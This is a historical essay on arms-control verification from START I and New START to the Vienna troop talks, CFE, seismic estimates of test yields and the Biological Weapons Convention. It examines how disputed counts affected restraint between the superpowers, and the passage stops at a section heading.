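The Americans and Soviets first exchanged full data and allowed inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. START I, which they signed on 31 July 1991, extended this to strategic forces. Each side listed the missiles, launchers, bombers and bases it had as of 1 September 1990, with their locations and technical characteristics. Each agreed to update its lists every six months, and within five days of most changes. Inspectors could make up to 15 visits a year to check the updated data. The treaty also provided for other inspections, exhibitions of weapons and recordings of missile tests.

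The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, an official American commentary, explains that listing a figure in the document did not make it "agreed", and either side could still challenge it. But the two sides had agreed on the number of warheads attributed to each existing type of missile. Each government could therefore dispute the other's figures, but could not reopen the rules for turning them into a total.

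Negotiators assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile because counting every warhead directly would have been intrusive and slow. Each SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, counted as ten warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 of them, which made 3,080 warheads without anyone having to look inside the missiles. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a research group in Moscow, later noted that some of these missiles carried only one warhead but still counted as ten.

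A hypothetical force shows how much a warhead count depends on the counting rule. Suppose a state has ten missiles of a type that START I counts as carrying ten warheads each, but loads only six on each. It also has ten American-type bombers, each carrying 20 long-range cruise missiles.

- The actual number of weapons is 10 × 6 + 10 × 20 = 260.
- Under START I, each missile counts as ten, and each such bomber also counts as ten, up to a limit of 150 bombers. The total is 100 + 100 = 200.
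- Under New START, inspectors count the warheads really on the missiles, and each bomber counts as one. The total is 60 + 10 = 70.

START I undercounted bombers partly because they take hours to arrive, which makes them less useful than missiles for a surprise attack, and partly as a result of bargaining. Yuri Nazarkin, the chief Soviet negotiator from 1989, recalls in his chapter *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that a bomber with only gravity bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead. He considers this the biggest Soviet concession, because the Americans had far more bombers. In a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, an American participant in the 1986 Reykjavik summit remembers his "pleasant surprise" when the Soviet chief of staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, proposed the rule.

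Negotiators fought as hard over definitions as over numerical limits. The Soviets wanted to limit air-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, which was as far as their interceptor aircraft could reach. The Americans proposed 1,500 kilometres, then 1,000, then 800, because they were developing an 800-kilometre missile called Tacit Rainbow. They accepted 600 in May 1990, after promising that Tacit Rainbow would never carry a nuclear warhead.

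Nobody found a way to verify a limit on cruise missiles carried by ships and submarines. Under an arrangement outside the treaty, each side announced its deployments every year and kept them at or below 880. Both sides therefore accepted a cap, though a high one on a secondary weapon, without being able to verify each other's numbers.

### Why one total does not say who is ahead

The Federation of American Scientists (1991) summarises the START I data. By September 1990 each superpower could find a measure on which it led.

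| Forces under START I rules, 1 September 1990 | United States | Soviet Union | START I limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| All accountable warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
| Missile throw-weight (tonnes) | 2,361 | 6,626 | 3,600 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 162 | none separately |

The American lead of 292 in accountable warheads depends on how the parties counted one Soviet missile, the SS-N-18. They agreed to reduce the count for each of these submarine missiles from seven warheads to three. The Soviet Union had 224 of them, so at seven warheads each its total would have been 896 higher, at 11,167.

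The size of the warheads matters too, and simply adding up their megatons is misleading. A bigger explosion wastes more of its energy on destroying the same place many times over. The radius within which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area grows with the square of the radius. The area destroyed therefore grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. Analysts use this to calculate equivalent megatonnage:

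Equivalent megatonnage = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

One 1-megaton warhead has an equivalent megatonnage of 1. Ten 100-kiloton warheads contain the same total energy but have an equivalent megatonnage of about 2.15, because each contributes 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.215. Spread over a city, the ten smaller warheads would destroy about twice the area.

The comparison is different for silos, because a warhead has to land very close to destroy one. The usual measure divides yield to the power of two-thirds by the square of the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore makes a warhead four times as effective, as does increasing its yield eightfold. Accuracy matters far more than yield, but satellites cannot photograph it. The fear that Nitze described depended on Soviet accuracy, which nobody in the West could observe well, and American officials in the 1970s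 did not know that the Soviets were struggling to make their MIRVs accurate enough to destroy silos.

### The warheads outside the count

START I covered strategic weapons but not artillery shells, short-range missiles, mines, torpedoes or warheads in storage, though both sides withdrew many of the shorter-range weapons unilaterally in 1991. Western governments had only estimates of the total Soviet stockpile.

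In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said the Soviet stockpile had reached 45,000 warheads in 1986. Western analysts had generally put the peak at about 33,000. If Mikhailov was right, they had missed about 12,000 warheads, more than START I counted in the entire Soviet strategic force.

No public documents have ever supported his figure. Russia has not published a history of its stockpile, whereas the United States released its totals in 2010, showing a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967. Independent analysts now estimate a Soviet peak of about 40,000, between the earlier Western estimate and Mikhailov's figure. Mikhailov ran the ministry that built the warheads, so he was in a position to know, but he was also seeking Western money to dismantle them and dispose of their uranium, which gave him a reason to choose a high figure. The safest conclusion is that the Western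 estimate was too low by thousands and that nobody outside Russia knows by how many.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, SALT II and START I without either knowing how many warheads the other owned. The ceilings they set required an agreed number, but not a complete count.

### Did the counts bring restraint?

The order of events suggests that political decisions came before a shared count. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings in 1974, more than four years before their governments had an agreed data base. They chose 2,400 delivery vehicles because it was a round number near what both sides had. In the 1978 table, the Americans were 116 below that ceiling and the Soviets 104 above it. Under the lower ceiling of 2,250, due at the end of 1981, the Soviets would have had to give up 254 delivery vehicles and the Americans 34. The treaty never entered into force, so this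 requirement never took effect.

Dobrynin recalled that Soviet diplomats asked only who had more and insisted on reaching the same level. *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899*, a thesis on Soviet policy up to 1987, concludes that Moscow would sign agreements only if it had parity in military strength, and that when it was behind it negotiated while it built. SALT I fits this pattern, since the Soviet Union went from around 1,000 ICBMs to around 1,500 during the talks, according to Russian Life (2007). American critics concluded that the agreement had endorsed the build-up. Advocates of parity in Washington could answer that the United States had no plans to build more silos, so a freeze took nothing from it and stopped a rival that was adding some 200 a year.

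The best evidence that the counts had an effect is how the two governments behaved afterward. The Soviet Union stopped adding ICBM silos after 1972 and had fewer by 1978, though Kissinger conceded in his notes that it may not have intended to build more anyway. But both governments also observed SALT II, at least by their own account, for years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended any hope of ratification. Reagan kept to the limits until 1986 even though he accused Moscow of violations. Goodwill was scarce, so it is hard to explain this restraint that way. A definite ceiling that satellites could check gave each side a reason to stay below it as long as the other did.

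START I required much more restraint, with both sides cutting accountable warheads by more than 40 per cent. Here too, a political struggle nearly decided the outcome by itself. In March 1990 a meeting in Moscow about how to count the warheads on bombers turned into an argument about whether the Soviet Union needed a treaty at all. Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party's secretary for defence, wanted to stop the talks, but Mikhail Gorbachev overruled him. Baklanov joined the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, three weeks after the treaty was signed. Had he won in 1990, there would have been no cuts, even with equally good data and inspection rules.

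*Negotiating Primacy* gives another reason to doubt how mutual the restraint was. The limit on throw-weight required the Soviet Union to cut 46 per cent and the United States nothing. The limit on heavy missiles halved a force that only the Soviets had. The accurate American submarine missiles, the greatest danger to Soviet silos, remained largely unrestricted. On this account, the Americans chose measures that counted Soviet strengths as threats and left out their own. That explains the terms better than it explains why Moscow signed. Both sides still had to cut thousands of warheads, and Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race that the Soviet economy could not afford.

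The counts seem to have mattered most after the leaders had accepted rough parity. They turned that acceptance into a limit each side could check, and they helped the limit survive when relations worsened. I can find no episode in SALT or START in which a new count led either government to accept parity.

### New START and its end

New START, which took effect in 2011, came closer than any earlier treaty to counting real warheads. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side declared how many warheads its missiles carried. Inspectors then chose a missile at a base, and the hosts opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections. Bombers still counted as one warhead each, although a B-52 can carry 20 cruise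 missiles.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but promised to stay within the limits. The last figures both sides exchanged, from September 2022, were 1,549 Russian warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,420 American warheads on 659. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

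Under a 1988 agreement that does not depend on New START, the United States and Russia notify each other before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. Satellites still photograph silos, bomber bases and submarines in port. But the promises not to interfere with satellites or conceal weapons from them lapsed with the treaty, as did the duty to declare how many warheads each missile carries.

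Independent analysts now estimate the number of deployed warheads from photographs, budgets and official statements. Their totals do not match New START's even when neither country has cheated. For 2025 they put deployed American strategic warheads at about 1,670, above the treaty's ceiling of 1,550, because they included about 300 weapons stored at bomber bases. Both countries also keep spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, and the silos would look the same in satellite images before and after.

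## Two disputed numbers: troops in Central Europe and the size of underground tests

Soldiers are harder to count by satellite than missile silos because they go indoors. In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the alliance led by the Soviet Union, began talks in Vienna on cutting their forces in Central Europe. After more than fifteen years they still had not agreed how many troops the Pact had there, and the talks ended without a treaty. In the same period the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. That dispute depended on how to convert the size of a tremor into kilotons. The tests seem to have stayed within the limit even while the two governments argued about it.

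### How many soldiers the Pact had

The talks covered forces in West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on one side, and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. Western governments called them talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions. Eastern governments rejected the word "balanced" because it implied that they should cut more than the West, which was what NATO meant by it.

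NATO wanted each side to reduce its forces to about 700,000 ground troops, or 900,000 including air forces. According to Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, NATO's opening estimate was 925,000 ground troops for the Pact and 777,000 for itself. The Pact replied that the two sides already had equal forces and proposed equal cuts of about 17 per cent. It gave no figures of its own until June 1976. Bowman (1985), in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, compares those figures with the Western estimates. The last row is the number of ground troops the Pact would have had to remove to reach 700,000.

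| Warsaw Pact forces in the area, January 1976 | Western estimate | Eastern figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 962,000 | 805,000 | 157,000 |
| Air forces | 200,000 | 182,300 | 17,700 |
| Total | 1,162,000 | 987,300 | 174,700 |
| Ground troops to remove | 262,000 | 105,000 | 157,000 |

NATO would have had to give up about 91,000 ground troops. By NATO's count, the Pact would have lost nearly three soldiers for each one NATO lost, but by the Pact's count the cuts would have been almost equal. The Western estimate of the Pact's ground forces was only about a fifth higher than the Eastern one, but the cut based on it was two and a half times as large.

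The Pact's total also looked suspiciously close to NATO's. The CIA's *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations* (August 1974) had put NATO's forces in the area at 987,000, within a few hundred of what the Pact declared for itself two years later. That may be a coincidence, but a government that wanted to show parity would have had reason to declare such a number.

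Part of the gap came from definitions. Brady explains that NATO counted everyone in an army uniform as a member of the ground forces, while the Pact counted people who did jobs ground forces normally do. A conscript in army uniform who built roads would therefore count under NATO's rule but might not under the Pact's. Bowman cites a 1983 congressional report that attributed about 80,000 of the missing men to Polish troops whom the Pact did not regard as active combat forces. The report found smaller differences over East German and Czechoslovak troops, which might reflect definitions or ordinary errors in Western intelligence.

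Differences in definition did not obviously explain about 50,000 missing Soviet soldiers, the equivalent of more than four divisions. Western officials worried most about this gap because it was the most likely sign of concealment.

Western intelligence could not settle the matter either. Hill (1983), *MBFR Options*, a paper on the American choices in Vienna that the State Department sent to the White House in August 1983, acknowledges that intelligence had no direct means of counting men. Analysts identified units and estimated how many men each contained, using assumptions about how fully the Pact manned them. If an analyst correctly counts 50 divisions with places for 12,000 men each, but thinks they are 90 per cent full when they are 80 per cent full, the estimate is 60,000 too high. The paper expresses low confidence in estimates of non-combat troops, who made up about a quarter of the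 Pact's ground forces. On the Western figures that was some 240,000 men, well above the whole gap.

The allies did not entirely agree among themselves. The American delegation at a NATO conference had instructions, later released by the CIA, to record a reservation if the others voted for totals materially higher than those agreed in June.

After both sides updated their data in 1980, the gap in ground troops was still about 150,000. In January 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* put it at about 180,000. Random errors would probably have made the gap vary more, so its steadiness suggests that at least one side kept making the same choice. That choice could have been a Pact counting rule, a Pact deception or a Western assumption about how full the barracks were.

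### Whether the number blocked the treaty

The case that the disputed troop count blocked the treaty is strongest from June 1978, when the Pact accepted a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops. The sides now agreed on the ceiling, but the Pact made its acceptance conditional on the use of its own data. NATO insisted that nobody could calculate or verify the cuts without an agreed starting count. The Pact called the data dispute bogus and said NATO was requesting figures on individual divisions to collect intelligence.

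Another reading is that neither side much wanted a treaty, and the dispute gave both an acceptable reason not to sign one. Brady writes that no one involved in preparing the talks expected an early and significant reduction. The Soviet Union had agreed to them in exchange for a conference on European security, where it hoped to win recognition of the borders drawn after 1945. President Nixon could use the talks against Senator Mike Mansfield, who wanted to bring American troops home. Nixon could argue that the United States should not withdraw troops for nothing when it might get concessions for them in Vienna.

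Ten years later American officials still valued the talks for this purpose. One argument in the 1983 paper against standing firm on data was that an obvious deadlock might make the talks useless for resisting pressure from Congress for unilateral cuts. The paper also warned that signs of progress could lead Western Europeans to press for quick reductions. Officials who fear both deadlock and progress are likely to want the talks to continue indefinitely.

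They had military reasons too. After leaving Central Europe, Soviet troops would be about 600 kilometres from the border between the two Germanies and American troops about 6,000. Bowman, a US Air Force officer, thought a treaty on the terms then under discussion would leave NATO worse off even if the Pact honoured it. Bluth, a professor of international studies who worked in East German archives, finds that the Eastern governments wanted to preserve their advantages while constraining West Germany's forces.

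In December 1985 NATO tested the claim that the data were the obstacle by dropping its demand for agreed figures before the first withdrawals. It proposed small American and Soviet cuts with inspections to follow, but no treaty resulted. In May 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Force Reduction Talks Resume in Vienna* reported that the sides were far apart on verification and hoped at most for a first agreement covering fewer than 20,000 troops.

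This is good evidence that the number was not the only obstacle, though it doesn't show that the number was a pretext. Inspectors would have counted soldiers, so a Soviet government that had understated its forces would have had the same reason to refuse inspections as to refuse the Western data. The 1983 paper had already suggested that random inspections might push the Pact either to accept the Western figures or to quietly bring its forces into line with its own figures. Most likely, the data dispute was real, and no leader before Gorbachev wanted a treaty enough to make the concessions needed to resolve it.

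Both sides showed some restraint outside the talks without waiting for an agreed count. In October 1979 Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw up to 20,000 soldiers from East Germany, and his government later said it had done so. That December NATO decided to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe, but it also decided to deploy new missiles there.

### What changed in 1989

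In July 1988 the Pact's defence ministers met in Warsaw to discuss publishing their data. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, Dmitri Yazov, the Soviet minister, told them that the figures had to be exact. He said the other side already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks and would expose any lie. "We can no longer hide anything," he told them. He did not say whether the 1976 figures had been honest, but he evidently thought Western estimates were by then good enough to make concealment pointless.

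NATO published its estimates in November 1988, and the Pact published its figures on 30 January 1989. The figures below, from the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, cover Europe as far as the Ural Mountains, a much larger area than the Vienna talks did.

| | Pact forces, NATO's figure | Pact forces, Pact's figure | NATO forces, NATO's figure | NATO forces, Pact's figure |
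|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 3,090,000 | 3,573,100 | 2,213,593 | 3,660,230 |
| Tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 | 16,424 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 71,560 | 14,458 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 10,659 | 3,977 | 11,205 |

These figures were further apart than the ones that had stalled Vienna. The Pact's count of NATO personnel was 1.4 million higher than NATO's own, mainly because it included sailors and airmen. The Pact also counted light tanks, which NATO left out, and guns down to 75 millimetres, where NATO stopped at 100. An American official complained in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* that the Pact had also included American forces with missions outside Europe. A few months earlier, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research body in London, had published a third set of figures, in which NATO had slightly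 more troops than the Pact.

The sides could negotiate anyway, because the two sets of figures led to similar cuts in the weapons that mattered most. NATO proposed limiting each alliance to 95 per cent of NATO's current number of tanks. The Pact would have to remove about 35,900 tanks by NATO's figures and about 30,300 by its own. In the troop talks, the two estimates of the Pact's cut had differed by a factor of two and a half. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Pact's numbers were "in the right ballpark" and that Moscow had accepted that the side with more should cut more (*East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*).

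Diplomats formally closed the old talks on 2 February 1989. *Lessons from Failure* predicts that people will come to consider them the most resounding failure of postwar arms control. New negotiations on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened in March, and 22 states signed a treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) says the treaty was meant to make surprise attacks and large offensives harder. The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

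The negotiators wrote definitions into the treaty without settling whose 1989 totals had been right. A tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and artillery started at 100 millimetres, as in NATO's figures. Equal ceilings also made the starting totals less important, because inspectors mainly had to check the weapons that remained. The Soviet Union had already accepted inspections on its territory in the Stockholm agreement of 1986, which let foreigners observe large military exercises and gave the host country no right to refuse.

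Disputes over the data continued after the signing. The Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, and reassigned others to coastal defence and other units that it claimed were exempt. American analysts also thought that the Soviet declaration was 20,000 to 40,000 items short. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!*, President Bush refused in February 1991 to submit the treaty to the Senate because of the exemptions, but diplomats resolved the shortfall in the same weeks. The documents that supported the Soviet figures included a letter the Soviet foreign minister had sent to Washington before the signing. That June, Moscow gave way on most of the equipment it had claimed was exempt.

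By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, but they did so after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Soviet Union had broken up. Gorbachev had announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops in December 1988, before the Pact published its data or the new talks began. His decision to reduce the Soviet army explains the treaty better than the Pact's openness does, and it also explains that openness.

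### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over nuclear testing was at first about the number of inspections. In 1958 Western and Eastern scientists agreed in Geneva on a design for a network of stations to police a complete ban on tests. New American explosions soon showed that a test of a given size produced a weaker signal than the scientists had assumed, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. The Soviet government suspected that this finding was a pretext. The Americans now wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the two sides argued over how many visits to allow each year.

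The Americans had once asked for 20 on-site inspections a year. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered Kennedy two or three because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough. Dean remembered saying eight to ten. Early in 1963 the Americans came down to seven, and Khrushchev held to three. He later complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between the two leaders, that he had talked his colleagues into three and the Americans had made him look foolish.

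The two sides' figures differed by only four visits, and they reflected broader worries rather than a measurement of the danger. American senators feared that a few visits would miss secret tests, and Soviet officials believed that any visit could be used for spying. The sides had also not agreed how large an area a team could search or who would choose the place, so a compromise on five visits would not have finished the negotiation.

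The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could detect such tests with its own instruments, and the treaty required no inspections. It left out underground tests, so the failure to agree on a number narrowed the limit but did not prevent it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed weapons development, since the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground.

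### How a tremor becomes a yield

On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. Each had to estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres.

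Seismologists measure the first waves to arrive and express their strength as a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit more means waves ten times as large. Magnitude and yield are related by

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant b states how quickly magnitude rises with yield, and a sets the level for a particular test site. At b = 0.75, an explosion with ten times the yield makes waves about 5.6 times as large. Turning the formula round gives

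yield = 10^((magnitude − a) / b)

The value of a depends partly on the rock around the explosion, because hard, wet rock passes on more of the energy than dry, porous rock. It also depends on the mantle underneath. The upper mantle under Nevada, where the United States tested, is hot and absorbs much of the signal. The upper mantle under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder, and the waves pass through it more easily. Distant instruments therefore record a bigger tremor from the same bomb if it explodes in Kazakhstan than if it explodes in Nevada.

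The seismologist John Murphy published constants of 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada in 1981. Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published 4.45 and 0.75 for the Soviet site in 1992, when much better data were available. Take a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.08:

- With the Soviet site's constants, (6.08 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.17, and 10^2.17 is about 150 kilotons.
- With Nevada's constants, (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, and 10^2.67 is about 460 kilotons.

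An analyst who used the Nevada formula would accuse the Soviet Union of testing at three times the limit when it had tested right at the limit. American analysts knew that the two sites differed, and most of the argument was about how much to subtract from Soviet magnitudes before applying the formula. In this example, subtracting 0.2 gives about 260 kilotons, which is well above the limit, and subtracting 0.4 gives about 150, which is at the limit.

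The treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the yields, dates, depths and positions of two past tests from each geologically distinct area. With these known yields, analysts could have determined the constants for the Soviet site. But the parties were to exchange the data only when they ratified the treaty. Opponents of ratification argued that the United States could not verify the limit, but without ratification it did not receive the data that would have helped it do so.

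### Charges of cheating

In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet government denied this and accused the United States of exceeding the limit. Some leading seismologists thought the American charge was mistaken. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey had argued in 1982 that, with a proper correction for the Soviet site, the largest Soviet tests were near 150 kilotons. In 1986 the CIA adopted a new method that produced lower estimates.

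A single estimate above the 150-kiloton limit was weak evidence of cheating. At the time, about 95 per cent of estimates made from distant instruments were within a factor of two of the true yield. Suppose a country always tests at exactly 150 kilotons. If the errors are symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, half the estimates will be above the limit, and about one in forty will be above 300 kilotons. To detect cheating, an analyst has to check whether the estimates as a whole are centred too high.

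The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reviewed studies of this kind in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). It concluded that the Soviet Union was keeping to some limit, and that the best estimate of that limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. The pattern is hard to explain if Soviet designers were ignoring the treaty, though a few tests could still have gone slightly over the limit. The two governments had allowed for this in 1974 by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

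### Measuring the same explosions

Sykes and Evernden could not prove their correction until people outside the Soviet Union knew the true yields of enough Soviet tests. Private scientists began working on this problem in 1986, when the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so the stations had no Soviet explosions to record, but the scientists could study how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

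In 1988 the two governments measured two explosions together in the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States set off the first in Nevada on 17 August with Soviet scientists present, and the Soviet Union set off the second at its Kazakh site on 14 September with Americans present. They chose yields between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb and sent electrical pulses along it. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the returning pulses showed how fast it was getting shorter. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster, so analysts could estimate the yield from the speed. The method required no assumption about the mantle, but analysts had to know the properties of the nearby rock, and the monitoring side had to send people to the other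 side's test site. American officials claimed it was accurate to within about 30 per cent.

Both teams also recorded the explosions on seismographs. In 1989 Sykes and Göran Ekström published an analysis that used only seismic waves and put the Kazakh explosion at a little over 110 kilotons, close to the measurements made at the site. Seismologists who had argued for a large correction now had a Soviet test of known size to support it. That same year three Soviet scientists published data, including yields, on 96 underground tests conducted at Semipalatinsk before 1973. One of the scientists was Viktor Mikhailov, the future minister whose figure for the Soviet warhead stockpile nobody has been able to confirm. The test data were more useful because foreigners could compare them with tremors they had recorded at the time.

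Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol in June 1990 that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty finally entered into force on 11 December, seven weeks after the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test.

Another group of scientists, the Group of Scientific Experts, had worked on detection since 1976. It met under the disarmament conference in Geneva and included specialists from both alliances. The group designed a worldwide network for recording and exchanging seismic data, but did not consider whether any country had broken a treaty. Its members studied how many stations the network would need and what each should report, and they tested their answers in large trials in 1984, 1991 and from 1995. Their work became the basis for the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which still has not entered into force.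 Some governments have since begun joint tests of AI models, also hoping that people who run the same test will come to trust the result.

### Why the limit on tests held

Disputes over physical quantities can be as hard to settle as disputes over political ones, even though the rock beneath Kazakhstan has the same properties whoever measures it and the number of soldiers in Poland depends on who counts as a soldier. The CFE negotiators agreed on the definition of a tank in less than two years, while the American government did not accept the seismologists' answer until it had reasons to.

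The form of the two limits made more difference. Each government could obey a cap of 150 kilotons without agreeing with the other on a measurement. Doubts about Soviet yields gave American officials a grievance, but they did not prevent either side from keeping its own tests under the cap. In Vienna, the Pact would have had to remove all its troops above 700,000, so the two sides could not settle the size of the cuts until they agreed on how many troops it had. The CFE treaty still depended on data, but its equal ceilings and inspections made errors in the opening figures matter much less.

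The cap also required little sacrifice. Weapon designers could test a large bomb at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield, and by the mid-1970s both arsenals were moving towards smaller, more accurate warheads. A troop treaty would have weakened the Soviet Union's hold on Eastern Europe, where its soldiers also kept governments in power. This contrast could explain much of the difference in outcome even if both numbers had been equally uncertain, so these two cases cannot show how much an agreed number matters when a limit requires a large sacrifice.

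In their 1983 paper on options for the Vienna troop talks, American officials cited the threshold treaty as a warning against concluding agreements before the parties fully understand how they will verify them. It was an odd example, because by then both governments had apparently kept to the treaty's limit on the size of underground tests for seven years without agreeing on how to check it.

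## Restraint without an agreed count: biological weapons, nuclear winter and the withdrawals of 1991

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return, and he did not know how many such weapons the Soviet Union had. In April 1972 the two countries and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (Suresh, 2025) calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty did not require members to declare what they owned, and it did not provide for inspectors.

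Washington and Moscow again acted without an agreed count in 1991, when they withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear warheads. In the years between, scientists had warned of a "nuclear winter", a danger that nobody could observe and whose estimated severity varied from model to model.

### Why states banned a weapon they could not count

Counting a stock of microbes would have been of little use to negotiators, because microbes multiply. If a culture doubles every hour, one gram becomes more than a tonne in 20 hours (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million), provided that the tanks are big enough and the nutrients last. A country with good laboratories and no stock may be more dangerous than one with an old stockpile. The drafters therefore set no numerical limits. Article I bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The test is purpose, as in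 the ban on blinding lasers, so a vaccine maker may hold a flask of anthrax bacteria that a weapons plant may not.

Nixon's government had concluded that it would lose very little by giving up biological weapons. The National Security Council reviewed the programme for six months and found that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the country already had nuclear weapons for retaliation. Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that a cheap means of mass killing would help weak countries more than strong ones, which gave Washington a reason to discourage everyone from developing it. Public anger also played a part, because thousands of sheep had died near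 an Army test site in Utah in 1968 after a nerve gas test.

Governments were much more cautious about banning chemical weapons. Many states kept them to deter a chemical attack, and the United States argued that these states would not disarm without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons first, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971. The ban on chemical weapons took until 1993. It requires members to declare their stocks in tonnes and admit inspectors, who had verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes by 2023. States insisted on this count for weapons they valued, though they had banned biological weapons without one because they thought them nearly useless.

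The biological convention took effect on 26 March 1975 with more than 40 members. David Ennals, a British minister, called it the first measure since the Second World War to involve destroying existing weapons, according to a history by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. The United States had already destroyed its military stocks. Later that year a Senate inquiry found that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order.

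### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its programme. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise while developing weapons for the military. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme at its height.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and American intelligence blamed a military laboratory in the city. The United States could not force an investigation, because the convention lets a state take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Outside experts disagreed as well. Meselson found the meat story plausible in the 1980s, but after the Soviet collapse he led a team to Sverdlovsk that mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.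 The team estimated that less than a gram of spores may have escaped.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Outsiders had needed an accident, a defector and a change of regime to learn of the Soviet programme, whereas satellites could quickly show them missile silos. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors, and the State Department still accuses it of running an offensive programme.

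Some former Soviet officials later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had closed its weapons plants, but the convention provided no inspectors who could have confirmed this to Moscow. The officials had an obvious motive to say this, but if they were telling the truth, the lack of verification encouraged the breach as well as hiding it.

Under the convention, restraint without an agreed count held in the United States but failed in the Soviet Union. The United States gave up its programme before there was a treaty and did not restart it even after accusing Moscow of a breach in 1980. Its restraint depended so little on Soviet behaviour that an agreed count would have added almost nothing. The Soviet leaders wanted the weapons more, and a ban that nobody could check did not stop them. The convention may even have helped them, since their main rival had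 disarmed.

### Attempts to add inspectors

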